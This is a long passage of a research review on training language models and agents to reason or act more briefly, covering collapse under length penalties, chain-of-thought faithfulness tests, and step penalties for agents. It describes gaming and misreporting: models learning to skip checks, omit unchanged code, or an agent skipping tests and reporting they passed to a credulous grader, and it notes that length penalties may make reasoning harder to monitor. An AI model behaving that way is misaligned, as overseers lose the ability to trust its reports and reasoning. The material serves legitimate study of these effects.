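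Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, identify this loop as the main cause of collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 1,200 steps under a range of rewards. All eight methods with a continuous length term for wrong answers collapsed, against one of six without it. In the mildest case, a weight of only 0.01 on wrong answers, MATH-500 accuracy changed as follows:

| Training step | Accuracy | Average tokens |
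|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| 400 | 87.8% | 2,879 |
| 600 | 76.0% | 1,598 |
| 800 | 65.4% | 1,005 |

By step 400, the penalty had cut token use by 48% and accuracy by one point. It still looked harmless, like the penalty in the RecGPT-Mobile-V2 experiment. Many reports of harmless penalties come from shorter runs, though steps differ in size between studies, so step counts alone are a poor way to compare run lengths.

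The explanation does not fit all of the evidence. The formula that Lee and colleagues give for their runs with small weights subtracts more points for short wrong answers than for long ones, which should encourage longer answers. Either the formula contains a sign error or something else caused those collapses. They also argue that GRPO's division can make the push towards brevity grow without limit, but with 16 attempts no standardised score can exceed 4. However, it is enough for the push to stay strong while the differences in length become trivial.

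Removing the penalty on wrong answers helped but wasn't enough. Lee and colleagues trained this version twice from different random starting points. One run ended at 84.4% accuracy with 59% fewer tokens, and the other ended at 59.6% accuracy. They suggest that a similar loop can start when all the correct answers become short and training keeps favouring the shortest.

Wu and colleagues found two more causes of collapse. In one experiment, they left wrong answers out of training entirely, so the model only compared short correct answers with overlong correct ones. It learned to prefer short answers, whether or not they were right, and stopped reasoning. Wrong answers therefore need to stay in the comparison with a low score, even if their length doesn't affect that score.

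The other route to collapse was training only on problems that the model solved at most half the time. GRPO gives a correct attempt three times as much weight when one attempt in four succeeds as when three in four do. On a hard problem with a tight limit, the one success may be a lucky short answer. Training on easier problems avoided the collapse and did about as well on hard tests as training on the full set.

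### Penalties that adjust or wait

Lee and colleagues' remedy, ACOER, applies its length penalty only to correct answers. It adjusts the length budget to the model's recent correct answers and raises the penalty by 2% at a time while accuracy holds. If accuracy falls by two points or more over 100 steps, it cuts the penalty by 5% at a time. On MATH-500, tokens fell by 62%, while accuracy fell only from 88.8% to 88.4%.

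The average does not show that accuracy fell on the hardest problems. On the easiest of the test's five levels, accuracy stayed at 97.7% with 79% fewer tokens, but on the hardest it fell from 78.4% to 74.6% with 53% fewer. Reinforcement learning without a length term had cut token use by 26% without lowering overall accuracy.

LEASH also limits the length penalty to correct answers, though less directly. A wrong answer scores −1, and no score can fall below −1, so a wrong answer loses nothing more for being long. On the smallest DeepSeek model, LEASH's adjustable penalty raised average accuracy on four math contests by 0.8 points and cut token use by 63%. A fixed penalty lowered accuracy by 1.6 points and cut token use by 58%. But on the stronger Qwen3 model with an 8,000-token target, accuracy fell by 5.5 points with the adjustable penalty and 5.7 with the fixed one. Adjusting the penalty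 doesn't help much if the target is too short for the problems.

In *Shorten After You're Right*, Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026) delay the length penalty until training accuracy is improving steadily. They then apply it only to correct answers that are much longer than the shortest correct one, so answers that are all similarly short are not pushed to become shorter. In math, answers were 33% shorter on average over the course of training, with no loss of performance. In a logic task, they were 40% shorter, and performance rose by 14 points. Because the answers generated during training are shorter, the method reduces the developer's training costs as well as the later cost of serving the model.

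### Whether long reasoning makes answers worse

If long reasoning caused errors, a length penalty could improve accuracy. Zhu and Li (*Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, a 2025 survey) cite many studies in which extremely long reasoning did not consistently help, and conclude that each task has a best length. This supports cutting reasoning that doesn't help, but does not establish that extra reasoning causes errors.

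Wrong answers tend to be longer. In the DLER tests, the original 7-billion-parameter model averaged 736 steps of reasoning in its wrong AIME attempts and 245 in its correct ones. Hard problems probably cause both the extra length and the errors, so the comparison doesn't show that longer reasoning causes wrong answers.

A better test is to interrupt a model at different points in its reasoning and make it answer. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, did this with Qwen3-14B on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Accuracy was 50.4% with no reasoning, 60.0% after 512 tokens, 70.8% after 2,048 and 76.6% after 8,192. Letting the model finish gave 76.8%, so the last stretch of reasoning added almost nothing on average but did not reduce accuracy. For some smaller models, accuracy fell slightly late in their reasoning.

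Carlon and colleagues also tested OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, which are trained to reason at different effort settings. Finished answers at low or medium effort were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate than high-effort runs stopped at the same length. At 512 tokens, most of this advantage came from the lower-effort runs having finished. High-effort runs could reach a higher final accuracy when allowed to finish.

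Long reasoning can therefore lower accuracy by using up the available tokens before the model answers. This may explain some of the gains after length training. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test where guessing among the four options should score 25%, the smallest DeepSeek model scored 17.2% before LEASH and 22.7% after. Because its score is still below chance, the model probably became better at producing a usable answer, and there is little reason to think it knows more science.

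### Small models and checkable answers

About four in ten of the training methods in Zhu and Li's survey start from the same two small DeepSeek models, and most are tested on math. The largest model that any of these teams trained to reason more briefly has 32 billion parameters. Liu, Zhou and colleagues tried only one version of their method on it because their computing power was limited, so there is little evidence on how the trade-off between shorter reasoning and accuracy changes with model size.

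Models trained to reason briefly in math also write less on other tasks. Wu and colleagues trained only on math problems, and their models also wrote shorter solutions to programming tasks. The effect on accuracy outside math has been mixed. Liu, Zhou and colleagues report higher accuracy for the smallest DeepSeek model on tests of science, law-school reasoning and general knowledge. After LEASH's tighter training, the Qwen3 model used 30% fewer tokens and lost 1.2 points on GPQA and 0.1 on MMLU-Pro. These losses were much smaller than its loss in math.

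Ling and colleagues trained only on GSM8K, and their results show that accuracy can drop on other problems before it drops much on problems like those in training. At α = 8, the larger model lost just 0.7 points of accuracy on GSM8K, but 3.9 on MATH-500 and 4.0 on AIME. A developer who tested only on problems like those in training would have thought the penalty barely affected accuracy.

A program can grade even the less familiar tests. None of these experiments applied a length penalty to work that is hard to grade, such as a research report.

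## Experiments on shorter reasoning, honesty and thoroughness

Training a model to write less on math problems may also change how it behaves on other tasks. In early 2026 two researchers spent just under two weeks looking for such side effects. They trained Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on math with Arora and Zanette's reward, which is lower for longer correct answers. They also trained control copies without the length penalty. For some tests they also used the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek models that Arora and Zanette had already trained.

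The most heavily penalised version of Qwen3-4B wrote about 15% as much as the original. Its accuracy on the 2025 AIME contest did not drop noticeably in the runs the two researchers checked, but they gave the model only one attempt at each problem, so they could have missed a loss of several points.

### The hint test

A chain of thought is faithful if it states what caused the model's answer. Researchers can't observe that cause directly, so they introduce one and check whether the reasoning mentions it. They first ask the model a multiple-choice question, often from the general-knowledge test MMLU. Then they ask it again with an added hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D". If the model switches from, say, B to D, the hint is the likely cause. The faithfulness score is the share of these switched answers whose chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

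*Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) used the professor hint on three reasoning models, and other teams have since adopted it. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that scores varied by 50 percentage points among 12 open models, with DeepSeek's R1 at 74.8% and its newer V3.2-Speciale at 89.9%.

The test also counts some answer changes that the hint did not cause. Suppose a model changes its answer on 6% of questions when asked the same thing twice. With three other options per question, about a third of those changes will match the hint by chance. On that 2% of questions, the test marks the reasoning as failing to acknowledge the hint's influence, even though the hint had none.

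Arora and Zanette ran the test on 5,000 MMLU questions. When the original DeepSeek model switched its answer after seeing a hint, it mentioned the hint 62.2% of the time. After training with a length penalty of strength α, it did so 58.3% of the time at α = 0.05, 48.0% at 0.1, 51.8% at 0.2 and 51.5% at 0.4. They concluded that more compression generally makes a model less faithful, but that the compressed models are still more faithful than a model never trained to reason at length, which mentioned the hint 30.1% of the time.

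The model trained with one of the milder penalties scored lowest, so scores don't fall steadily as the penalty increases. The comparison also leaves out the copy that Arora and Zanette trained with no penalty, so some or all of the fall could come from the math training itself.

### Mentioning the hint and relying on it

The two researchers found that faithfulness rose as the length penalty got stronger and as the number of training steps increased, in both Qwen3-4B and the Nemotron model. It also rose under a length penalty in Arora and Zanette's models.

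The two teams disagree mainly because they counted different things. Arora and Zanette searched the reasoning for words such as "Stanford" and "Professor". A model passes that test even if it writes that the professor favours D, adds that it should think for itself, and then answers D anyway. The other two researchers had a language model read the reasoning, and passed the model being tested only if its reasoning gave the hint as a reason for the answer.

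Both results can be true of the same model. With invented numbers, 100 switched answers might divide like this:

| What the reasoning does | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Never mentions the hint | 40 | 50 |
| Mentions it without giving it as a reason | 35 | 15 |
| Gives it as a reason | 25 | 35 |

Mentions fall from 60 to 50 while stated reliance rises from 25 to 35.

When the two researchers counted mentions instead, they reproduced Arora and Zanette's scores to within the margin of error for all but one of the models. They had to try the hint in several positions to do this, because the score depends heavily on whether the hint comes at the start, middle or end of the prompt. In their main tests they put it in the middle, where it caused the most switching. Two teams that both count mentions can therefore get quite different scores if they place the hint differently.

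Stated reliance is closer to what faithfulness means. If the professor's suggestion caused the answer, a chain of thought that mentions the suggestion only to dismiss it gives a false account of how the model reached that answer. But measuring stated reliance requires interpreting the text, and language models make mistakes when they do this. In a similar test by Zaman and Srivastava, the judging model agreed with their own labels 80% of the time.

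Anthropic researchers had noticed earlier that faithful chains of thought tended to be shorter than unfaithful ones. The penalty might therefore have raised the score only by making the model produce more short ones. To check this, the two researchers grouped Qwen3-4B's switched answers by length, measured the original model's score in each group, and calculated what it would have scored if its answers had been as short as the trained model's. For the strongest penalty, shorter answers accounted for about 41% of the rise. The other 59% came from the trained model being more faithful than the original at the same length.

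Every version of Qwen3-4B scored highest at about the same answer length and lower on shorter answers. An even stronger penalty might push most answers below that length and reverse the gain.

In a second test, when the model had switched its answer, the researchers showed it its own reasoning and asked whether the hint had been a significant input. Because models tend to favour either "yes" or "no" regardless of the question, they also asked it to confirm that it had not relied on the hint. When the original reasoning had mentioned the hint, the penalised model was more likely than the original model to admit using it, even when both read the same reasoning, written by the original model.

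The two researchers have no convincing explanation for the rise. In some answers, the model went back and forth between the right option and the hinted one, and seemed to get out of the loop only by appealing to the hint. One guess is that a length penalty changes how often this happens.

There was a theoretical reason to expect the opposite, since acknowledging a hint uses tokens, but neither team tested that prediction directly. They applied the penalty to math problems without hints, so training never penalized acknowledging one. They measured whether brevity learned in math affects behaviour elsewhere.

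*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a setting that would suit a direct test of whether a length penalty makes a model stop acknowledging where its answer came from. The paper's smallest model trains on arithmetic problems that come with a professor's guess, which is right 75% of the time. A model that copies the guess gets three-quarters of the problems right in a few tokens, and it gets no extra reward for saying where the answer came from. The test would train some copies of the model with a length penalty and others without one.

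### Omission and unfaithfulness

A chain of thought can also leave out the hint without misrepresenting the rest of the reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test wrongly classifies incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A model's computation is spread over billions of parameters, so an account of it in a few paragraphs has to leave things out.

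Researchers gave three small models questions with hints, and by the usual test at least 80% of the answers that switched after the hint were unfaithful. They then examined those failures in two other ways. First, they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of the failures in many settings, and in 60% in one, which showed that the reasoning had mattered in those cases. Second, they trained the model to forget single steps of its reasoning. For the smallest Llama model, this changed the answer in at least half of the cases they could test.

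These results show that the written reasoning often helps produce the answer, but it can still mislead readers. A hint might lead a model to write a one-sided argument for D, which might then lead it to answer D. Deleting the argument would change the answer, but a reader would not learn from it why the model argued for D. Zaman and Srivastava found that part of a hint's influence passes through reasoning that does not mention the hint.

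The researchers' other evidence is more directly about length. They drew 128 answers per question and estimated how often at least one of k answers would mention the hint. With the professor hint and 16 answers, the estimate was almost 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. They take this as a sign that tight token limits cause much of the apparent unfaithfulness.

But the experiments increased the number of attempts without changing the length of each one. A model that mentions the hint in 13% of its attempts has about an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16, but a user normally sees only one attempt. For two less conspicuous hints, one hidden in the formatting and one in the question's metadata, extra attempts made little difference, so more room to reason would probably not have helped with those hints either.

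If omissions were mainly due to lack of space, a length penalty should make them more common. Arora and Zanette's count of mentions fits this prediction, but the later finding on stated reliance does not. *Monitoring Monitorability* lists length penalties among the reasons it may become harder over time to oversee models by reading their reasoning.

### Skipped checks and missing code

Arora and Zanette also counted how often their 7-billion-parameter model used words that signal checking ("verify"), backtracking ("wait") or trying another approach ("alternatively") in its MATH-500 solutions. All three became rarer, as they would in any shorter text. The middle column below shows the approximate count expected if each had fallen only in proportion to length. These figures are approximate because the lengths come from an earlier version of the paper than the word counts.

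| Average per solution | Before training | If cut in proportion to length | After training, α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | 4.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Backtracking | 19.1 | 8.1 | 6.4 |
| Trying another approach | 6.3 | 2.7 | 2.1 |

The number of checks fell by a clearly larger proportion than the length of the reasoning, so the model wrote fewer checks per page. Its accuracy on the same test also fell by about ten points.

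The two researchers saw how this can happen during training. In their runs, the longest correct attempt at a problem used "wait" more often per token than the shortest. A penalty that favours the shortest correct attempt therefore also favours less backtracking, even though the reward doesn't include any term for backtracking. The difference between the penalised and unpenalised models disappeared outside math, where both backtracked at about the same rate per token when they followed a hint on MMLU.

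To examine thoroughness more closely, researchers gave Qwen3-4B a text of about 2,500 tokens with one misspelled word, "independant", and asked how many spelling errors it contained. The original model went through the text word by word and answered correctly in 94 of 100 attempts. After 100 steps of training at α = 0.4, the model answered correctly in 84.

In about half of its 16 wrong attempts, the penalised model had checked the text a paragraph at a time and reported no errors. Without those cases it would have made about eight mistakes, close to the original model's six, so this shortcut explains most of the drop in accuracy. The model chose it at the start of its reasoning, so the penalty had evidently affected how it planned the task as well as when it stopped. When told to work step by step, the model went back to checking word by word.

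A ten-point difference over 100 attempts is about 2.3 standard errors, which would be unusual by chance, but it comes from a single text. The comparison is also with the original model. A copy trained on math without a penalty would have been a better control, since math training alone might make a model less thorough with spelling.

The second task was to reorganise some code. The model received a class, which is a bundle of related functions called methods, and was told to turn one method into a standalone function and return the full, working code. On two of these tasks, the most heavily penalised model did much worse than the original. It wrote the new function correctly and copied the class up to where the old method had been, but then it often stopped, leaving out every later method.

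None of the missing methods needed any changes. When the researchers reordered the class so that a later method needed an edit, the model wrote that method out and its score recovered completely. They call this a nuanced form of laziness, because the model made every necessary edit and skipped only copying the unchanged methods.

How much the missing methods matter depends on how the output is used. A programmer who reads it and makes the edits by hand loses nothing, but a tool that overwrites the old file with it deletes working code, which is presumably why the instructions asked for all the code. The researchers also had a language model check the reasoning for signs that the methods would be missing, and it found none.

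The penalised model in this experiment was trained for 160 steps, and the copy without a penalty for 100. The extra training could have contributed to the omissions, though it is hard to see why more math practice would teach a model to stop copying a class halfway through unless shorter answers were rewarded.

### Refusals and ordinary chat

A refusal is one of the shortest answers a model can give. The two researchers sent about 2,500 requests for help with fraud or deception to Qwen3-4B, the Nemotron model and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and sorted the replies by whether the model complied, complied with a warning, refused with an explanation or refused tersely. At α = 0.4, terse refusals were roughly 5, 3 and 8 percentage points more common, respectively, than in the unpenalised copies. Refusals with an explanation became rarer. Compliance barely changed, rising in some models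 and falling in others.

So the penalty mostly affected how the models refused. A bare refusal is less useful to someone whose legitimate request resembles a fraudulent one, such as a bank employee writing a warning about scams, because it doesn't indicate how to rephrase the request.

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, found a larger effect on safety. They took models that other teams had trained to reason more briefly and compared them with the original models, and with the originals instructed to "Be concise." One of the training methods was L1, which uses reinforcement learning to make a model's reasoning fit a length target. On 400 harmful requests, the original Qwen3-8B responded safely 68.8% of the time. The instruction lowered this to 63.0%, and two versions of L1 lowered it to 58.8% and 58.0%. On a set of harmful tasks for agents, the original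 model completed 55.5%, the L1 models about 61%, and the original with the instruction 52.0%.

Zeng and colleagues had no copies trained in the same way without a length target. They note that even harmless extra training has weakened models' safety behaviour in earlier work, so L1's training data may have caused some of the loss. The two researchers did have copies trained without a length target and found little change in compliance, which makes that explanation more plausible. But they used different models and a narrower set of requests.

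The two researchers also looked for changes in ordinary use. They took 100 single-message requests from WildBench, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and had a language model compare the answers of Qwen3-4B trained with and without the penalty. They gave this judge only the answers, not the reasoning, and had it check for confident false statements, confusion, an inappropriate tone, and too much or too little information. The two versions were almost the same on all four measures.

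With 100 requests, only a large change would show up. If the penalty had doubled the share of answers with a confident false statement from 5% to 10%, the increase could easily have gone undetected.

### False statements under instructions to be brief

Researchers have tested far more models by prompting them for short answers. An instruction is easier to undo than training, but developers often use it for the same reason. Dora (2025) points out in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* that many applications ask for concise output to save tokens, time and money.

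Dora works at Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, and helped develop its Phare benchmark. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 leading models in English, French and Spanish. Some of the questions are built on falsehoods, many taken from satirical websites. One question asks which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if the party Rassemblement National wins the elections. No such plan exists, but one model replied that Italy was ready to send its Carabinieri under a confidential agreement between President Macron and Prime Minister Meloni.

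Le Jeune and colleagues asked such questions under several neutral system prompts and several that asked for brevity, such as "Answer the question briefly". Three language models voted on whether each answer resisted the false premise. Asking for brevity made a statistically significant difference for 11 of the 17 models, and lowered resistance to misinformation by up to 20%. By comparison, models' success at debunking a false claim fell by up to 15% when the user sounded sure of it.

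Dora suggests that a model goes along with a false premise when it doesn't have space to point it out, explain the error and supply the correct information. This is plausible, but "I know of no such plan" would have been a shorter answer than the story about the Carabinieri. The instruction may instead imply that the question has a short, factual answer. Six of the 17 models showed no significant effect, so it is possible to build a model that stays accurate when it has to be brief.

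Shorter answers can also be more accurate. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) tested 31 models on 1,485 standard problems and identified 115 on which small models did better than large ones. Four larger models and three small ones then answered these 115 problems again, with a limit of 50 words for math and 10 for reading comprehension. The larger models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to about 66.5%, while the small models' accuracy fell by about three points. Hakim concludes that large models make mistakes because they write too much.

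The gain is probably inflated because Hakim chose problems on which large models had done badly and small ones well. Almost any change to the prompt would tend to raise the large models' scores on those problems and lower the small models' scores. Running the short prompts on all 1,485 problems would give a fairer estimate. On the yes-or-no reading test BoolQ, where a model has to combine information from several sentences, the word limit did not narrow the gap.

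Short answers can also look more reliable than they are. If 2% of a model's statements are false, an answer with three statements has about a 6% chance of containing an error, and one with fifteen has a 26% chance. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model answered 50 questions from the same documents under concise, neutral and verbose prompts. The concise answers scored higher for sticking to the documents, partly because they gave the judge fewer claims to reject. Phare's questions avoid this bias because the judges decide whether the answer as a whole accepts a false premise.

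### False statements after training for brevity

Experiments by Zeng and colleagues let us compare instruction and training on the same models. The researchers gave the models questions, each with a passage that didn't contain the answer, and counted how often the models recognised that the answer was missing.

| Model | Original | Told to be concise | Trained with L1 (two versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
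| DeepScaleR 1.5B | 51.0% | 48.8% | 34.6%, 36.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 60.2% | 60.4% | 56.4%, 58.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.8% | 73.4% | 79.0%, 76.2% |

The scores are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests a set of 500 questions. With that many questions, differences of two or three points could easily be chance, and none of the instruction's effects were larger than that. The contrast with Phare fits Dora's explanation, because the honest answer here, that the passage doesn't contain the information, is already short.

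Lack of space can't explain why the smallest model lost about 15 points after L1 training. Zeng and colleagues observe that small models tend to lose the most on this test, and another model with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 53.2% to 36.4% after training with a method called Thinkless. Thinkless had taught it when to reason at length and when to answer directly, but on these unfamiliar questions it wrote roughly 40% more than the original model. That figure is calculated from Zeng and colleagues' efficiency score, which combines accuracy and length. Shorter reasoning therefore can't explain the model's extra errors on this test, even if the training caused them.

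The larger models show little sign of harm. A pruned version of QwQ, with 32 billion parameters, improved from 67.4% to 73.0%, though its rate of safe responses to harmful requests fell by ten points. Because the models differ in training data and methods as well as size, the table can't show that size protects the larger ones.

Zeng and colleagues also trained three models with their own method, which teaches a model to prefer shorter reasoning while taking safety and honesty into account. It shortened reasoning by 19.3%. On the unanswerable questions, two of the models improved by 3 and 7 points, and Qwen3-8B dropped by less than one point. Qwen3-8B's rate of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 68.8% to 65.0%. Other teams have shortened reasoning in math by 60% or more, and it is unclear whether the method would protect honesty with cuts that large.

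## Experiments on agents trained to take fewer steps

A step penalty works like a length penalty but charges for each agent step instead of each token. Training then favours whatever behaviour makes

Q − μ·S

largest. Q is the average score, as before, S is the average number of agent steps per attempt, and μ (mu) is the amount of score that each step costs. Many researchers count tool calls instead of steps. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) instead assigns a search agent a maximum number of searches and trains it to answer within that limit.

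A step penalty lowers the score as much for a short check as for a step with 2,000 tokens of reasoning. The command that runs a project's tests, for example, may take only 20 tokens to write, so the length penalty from the earlier example (λ = 0.000025) would lower the score by only 0.0005. The step penalty also applies to every search, every file the agent opens and, if the developer counts them as steps, every question to the user. The agent can reduce the penalty by thinking longer before it acts, putting several commands in one step, answering from memory or leaving something undone.

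### Optimal Tool Calls

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, describe an early method of this kind, Optimal Tool Calls (OTC). The model makes several attempts at a question, and n is the smallest number of tool calls in any correct attempt so far. A correct attempt with m calls then earns

sin(π·m / (m + n))

and a wrong one earns nothing. An attempt that matches the minimum earns 1. If the minimum is one call, an attempt with two earns 0.87 and an attempt with three earns 0.71. If the minimum is three, a fourth call lowers the reward only to 0.97, so extra calls matter less on questions that need many. When some attempt is right without any calls, OTC uses a second formula, cos(π·m / (2m + c)), where c is the maximum number of calls. With a maximum of four, one search lowers the reward to 0.87.

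This is the version for GRPO. The version for PPO, an older algorithm that doesn't compare attempts at the same question, always uses the second formula. Both versions of OTC multiply the score for correctness by the score for economy. When Wang and colleagues added the two scores instead, the model learned to earn reward by making fewer calls even when its answer was wrong.

The OTC experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, trained to answer factual questions with a search engine. The baseline, Search-R1, trains the same models without penalizing searches. The table gives searches per question and the share of answers that exactly matched the reference answer, with and without OTC.

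| Model and algorithm | Natural Questions: searches | Accuracy | HotpotQA: searches | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 1.74 → 1.01 | 40.3% → 35.5% | 1.72 → 1.03 | 27.9% → 26.0% |
| 3B, GRPO | 1.43 → 1.01 | 40.4% → 44.4% | 1.80 → 1.39 | 31.2% → 36.5% |
| 7B, PPO | 3.28 → 1.04 | 44.9% → 44.6% | 3.74 → 1.46 | 38.0% → 38.3% |
| 7B, GRPO | 1.70 → 0.99 | 39.9% → 44.4% | 2.11 → 1.01 | 34.1% → 36.6% |

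The larger model trained with PPO made 68% fewer searches on Natural Questions, and its accuracy fell by only 0.3 points, compared with 4.8 for the smaller model. Accuracy rose in the GRPO runs, perhaps partly because OTC delayed the collapse that GRPO training is prone to. Wang and colleagues also changed the prompt to tell the model to make every search count, so the penalty may not explain the whole reduction in searches. In math, where the tool was a Python interpreter, the 7-billion-parameter model made a third as many calls on AIME 2024 with no loss of accuracy, and solved one fewer problem on AIME 2025.

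Models with similar average accuracy can get different questions right. The larger PPO model was right and Search-R1 wrong on 6.5% of the questions in Natural Questions, while Search-R1 was right and the PPO model wrong on 6.9%. Any two training runs would differ on some questions, but the 6.9% could include cases where another search would have corrected the PPO model's mistake.

The score doesn't measure whether a correct answer has a source. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the larger GRPO model averaged 0.43 searches per question, so it answered at least 57% of them from memory. Its accuracy was 59.7%, compared with 57.8% for Search-R1. Wang and colleagues see this as better use of the model's own reasoning. That is reasonable for a quiz, but an answer without a source is less useful to someone who needs to verify it.

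Other teams have had worse results with OTC. *AdaTIR* (2026) tested it on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, allowing one tool call per problem, and found consistent losses of accuracy, including one of 14.2%. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used it to train a 27-billion-parameter model on web research. After 300 training steps, the model had almost stopped using tools, making 0.01 calls per attempt. But their 9-billion-parameter version made 39% fewer calls than the untrained model with no loss of success. Both teams were comparing OTC with their own methods and had to implement it themselves, so some of the difference may come from their implementations.

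### Which searches disappear

Agents waste many searches. The models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) could recognise that search results were useless, but this rarely made them stop searching. A good penalty would remove wasted searches and keep the ones that confirm a doubtful fact.

Ye and colleagues tried to separate the two. For each training task, a judge model estimated how many calls the task needed, B, and listed two or three facts that the agent had to find. A correct attempt earns

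1 + 0.5·tanh(γ·(1 − u)), where u = calls / B + share of listed facts not found

The tanh function rises smoothly from −1 to 1, which keeps the reward between 0.5 and 1.5. An exact repeat of an earlier call counts as two calls. The constant γ depends on an effort setting in the prompt. A call near the budget lowers the reward 2.25 times as much at low effort as at high effort.

If the agent answers correctly from memory, u is 1, the same as if it had found every listed fact and used its whole budget. The reward therefore reflects whether the agent has stopped looking up facts, but it gives no credit for finding a second source for a fact the agent already has. If the agent has found everything within a budget of four calls, a fifth call to confirm the answer lowers the reward for being right from 1 to 0.88 at the middle setting. An agent that would otherwise be right 80% of the time would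 have to be right at least 91% of the time after the check for it to be worthwhile.

Ye and colleagues tested the trained models on GAIA, a set of research tasks that can require searching the web, reading files and running code.

| Model | Untrained | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 27.5%, 8.3 calls | 31.9%, 5.0 calls | 31.9%, 7.6 calls |
| 9B | 40.2%, 8.3 calls | 39.8%, 3.4 calls | 43.8%, 4.4 calls |
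| 27B | 51.3%, 10.7 calls | 57.4%, 5.2 calls | 54.7%, 6.1 calls |

The gains in success may come from reinforcement learning in general, because the comparison is with untrained models. For the 9-billion-parameter model at low effort, over half of the savings came from runs that had reached the limit of 20 calls before training. Nearly all of those runs had ended in a wrong answer.

A second judge model labelled every call. Of the calls that training eliminated, it classed 58% as repeats, 20% as adding nothing new and 21% as necessary. The untrained model made roughly three necessary calls per task, and the trained model made about one fewer, with almost no change in its success rate.

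These labels probably undercount protective steps. The judge had the correct answer and instructions to count further confirmation as waste once the agent had enough information. It could therefore label a check unnecessary because the agent's answer was already correct, even though the agent didn't know that.

On one GAIA task, the untrained 27-billion-parameter model made 15 calls, many of them repeated searches for the same clinical trial. The trained model made three calls at low effort and seven at high effort. The four extra calls were all checks: two searches to confirm the trial's identity and two programs to verify the number the model had extracted. All three answers were correct, so the checks did not raise the score on this task.

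Ye and colleagues also used four sets of simpler questions, most of which require combining two facts and left less waste to remove. The 9-billion-parameter model did worse on all four. On one, 2Wiki, its success rate fell from 75.8% to 63.2% at low effort and to 70.4% at high effort.

Other methods weaken the penalty where extra calls are more likely to be useful. *Learning When Not to Act* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the penalty on questions the model often gets wrong. If three-quarters of the attempts at a question fail, a successful attempt can lose at most a quarter of its reward for using tools. On four sets of factual questions, the 7-billion-parameter model made 2.08 calls per question, compared with 2.87 after ordinary GRPO training. Its F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, rose from 46.8 to 51.6. The training also changed how much the model learns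 from each token, so the penalty alone may not explain the improvement. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) lets an agent use six calls on a four-call task before any penalty applies, which leaves room for two checks.

Rewarding results per call is riskier. Suppose a job has four parts and the reward is the number of parts completed divided by the number of calls. An agent that completes one part in one call and stops scores as well as one that completes all four in four calls. *ASTRA* (2026) tested a reward of this kind, and the number of turns dropped sharply before training collapsed. Training was stable when the reward combined this ratio with the share of the job completed. Even then, one extra call to check the finished job would lower the four-call agent's score from 1 to 0.89.

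### A bug fixed in twelve steps

Suppose an agent fixes a bug in 12 steps. It spends nine reading files and editing code, and three running tests. The first test run reproduces the bug, the second checks the fix, and the third uses the project's full test suite to see whether the change broke anything else. The agent's fixes work 85% of the time with these test runs and 70% of the time without them. The table shows the average reward with a penalty of 0.02 per step.

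| How the grader judges the fix | With tests, 12 steps | Without tests, 9 steps | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests catch every faulty fix | 0.85 − 0.24 = 0.61 | 0.70 − 0.18 = 0.52 | Testing |
| Hidden tests catch one faulty fix in five | 0.97 − 0.24 = 0.73 | 0.94 − 0.18 = 0.76 | Skipping the tests |
| The grader believes the agent's report | 1.00 − 0.24 = 0.76 | 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82 | Skipping the tests |

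If the hidden tests catch every faulty fix, the agent keeps its three test runs as long as the penalty per step is below 0.05. If they catch only one faulty fix in five, the penalty has to be below 0.01. If the grader simply accepts the agent's report that the fix works, any penalty makes the agent stop running tests.

OTC would penalize extra steps less in this case. If the quickest successful attempt took nine steps, one that took twelve would still receive a reward of 0.97. An agent that tested its work would receive much more reward on average than one that didn't if the hidden tests were perfect, and almost the same if the grader caught one fault in five.

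*Li²SAO* (2026) describes a typical hidden-test grader, which applies the agent's changes to a fresh copy of the project, restores the protected test files and runs the tests. The agent earns a reward of 1 only if the tests that the bug had broken now pass and the tests that passed before still pass. The second condition gives the agent a reason to run the full set of tests. If the grader tested only the reported bug, the agent would have no such reason, and a step penalty would train it to skip the full run.

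Even this grader misses any fault that its tests don't cover, such as a fix that works but is too slow on a large database. It also doesn't check what the agent tells the user. An agent that skips the tests and then writes that they all passed gets the same reward as one that admits skipping them.

In *Doing More with Less Tokens*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents with a grader that runs tests. They penalised the total tokens an agent read and wrote, including the history it re-read at each step. The penalty applied only when the agent solved a problem in more than 60% of its attempts (80% for the largest model), and it couldn't reduce the reward for a successful attempt below that for a failed one. They tested the agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems.

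| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | Problems solved | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 4.5 million |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 37.4% | 6.8 million |
| With OTC's penalty on tool calls | 32.4% | 4.0 million |
| With Li and colleagues' penalty | 40.0% | 4.5 million |
| The same, without the rules that put success first | 29.2% | 2.1 million |

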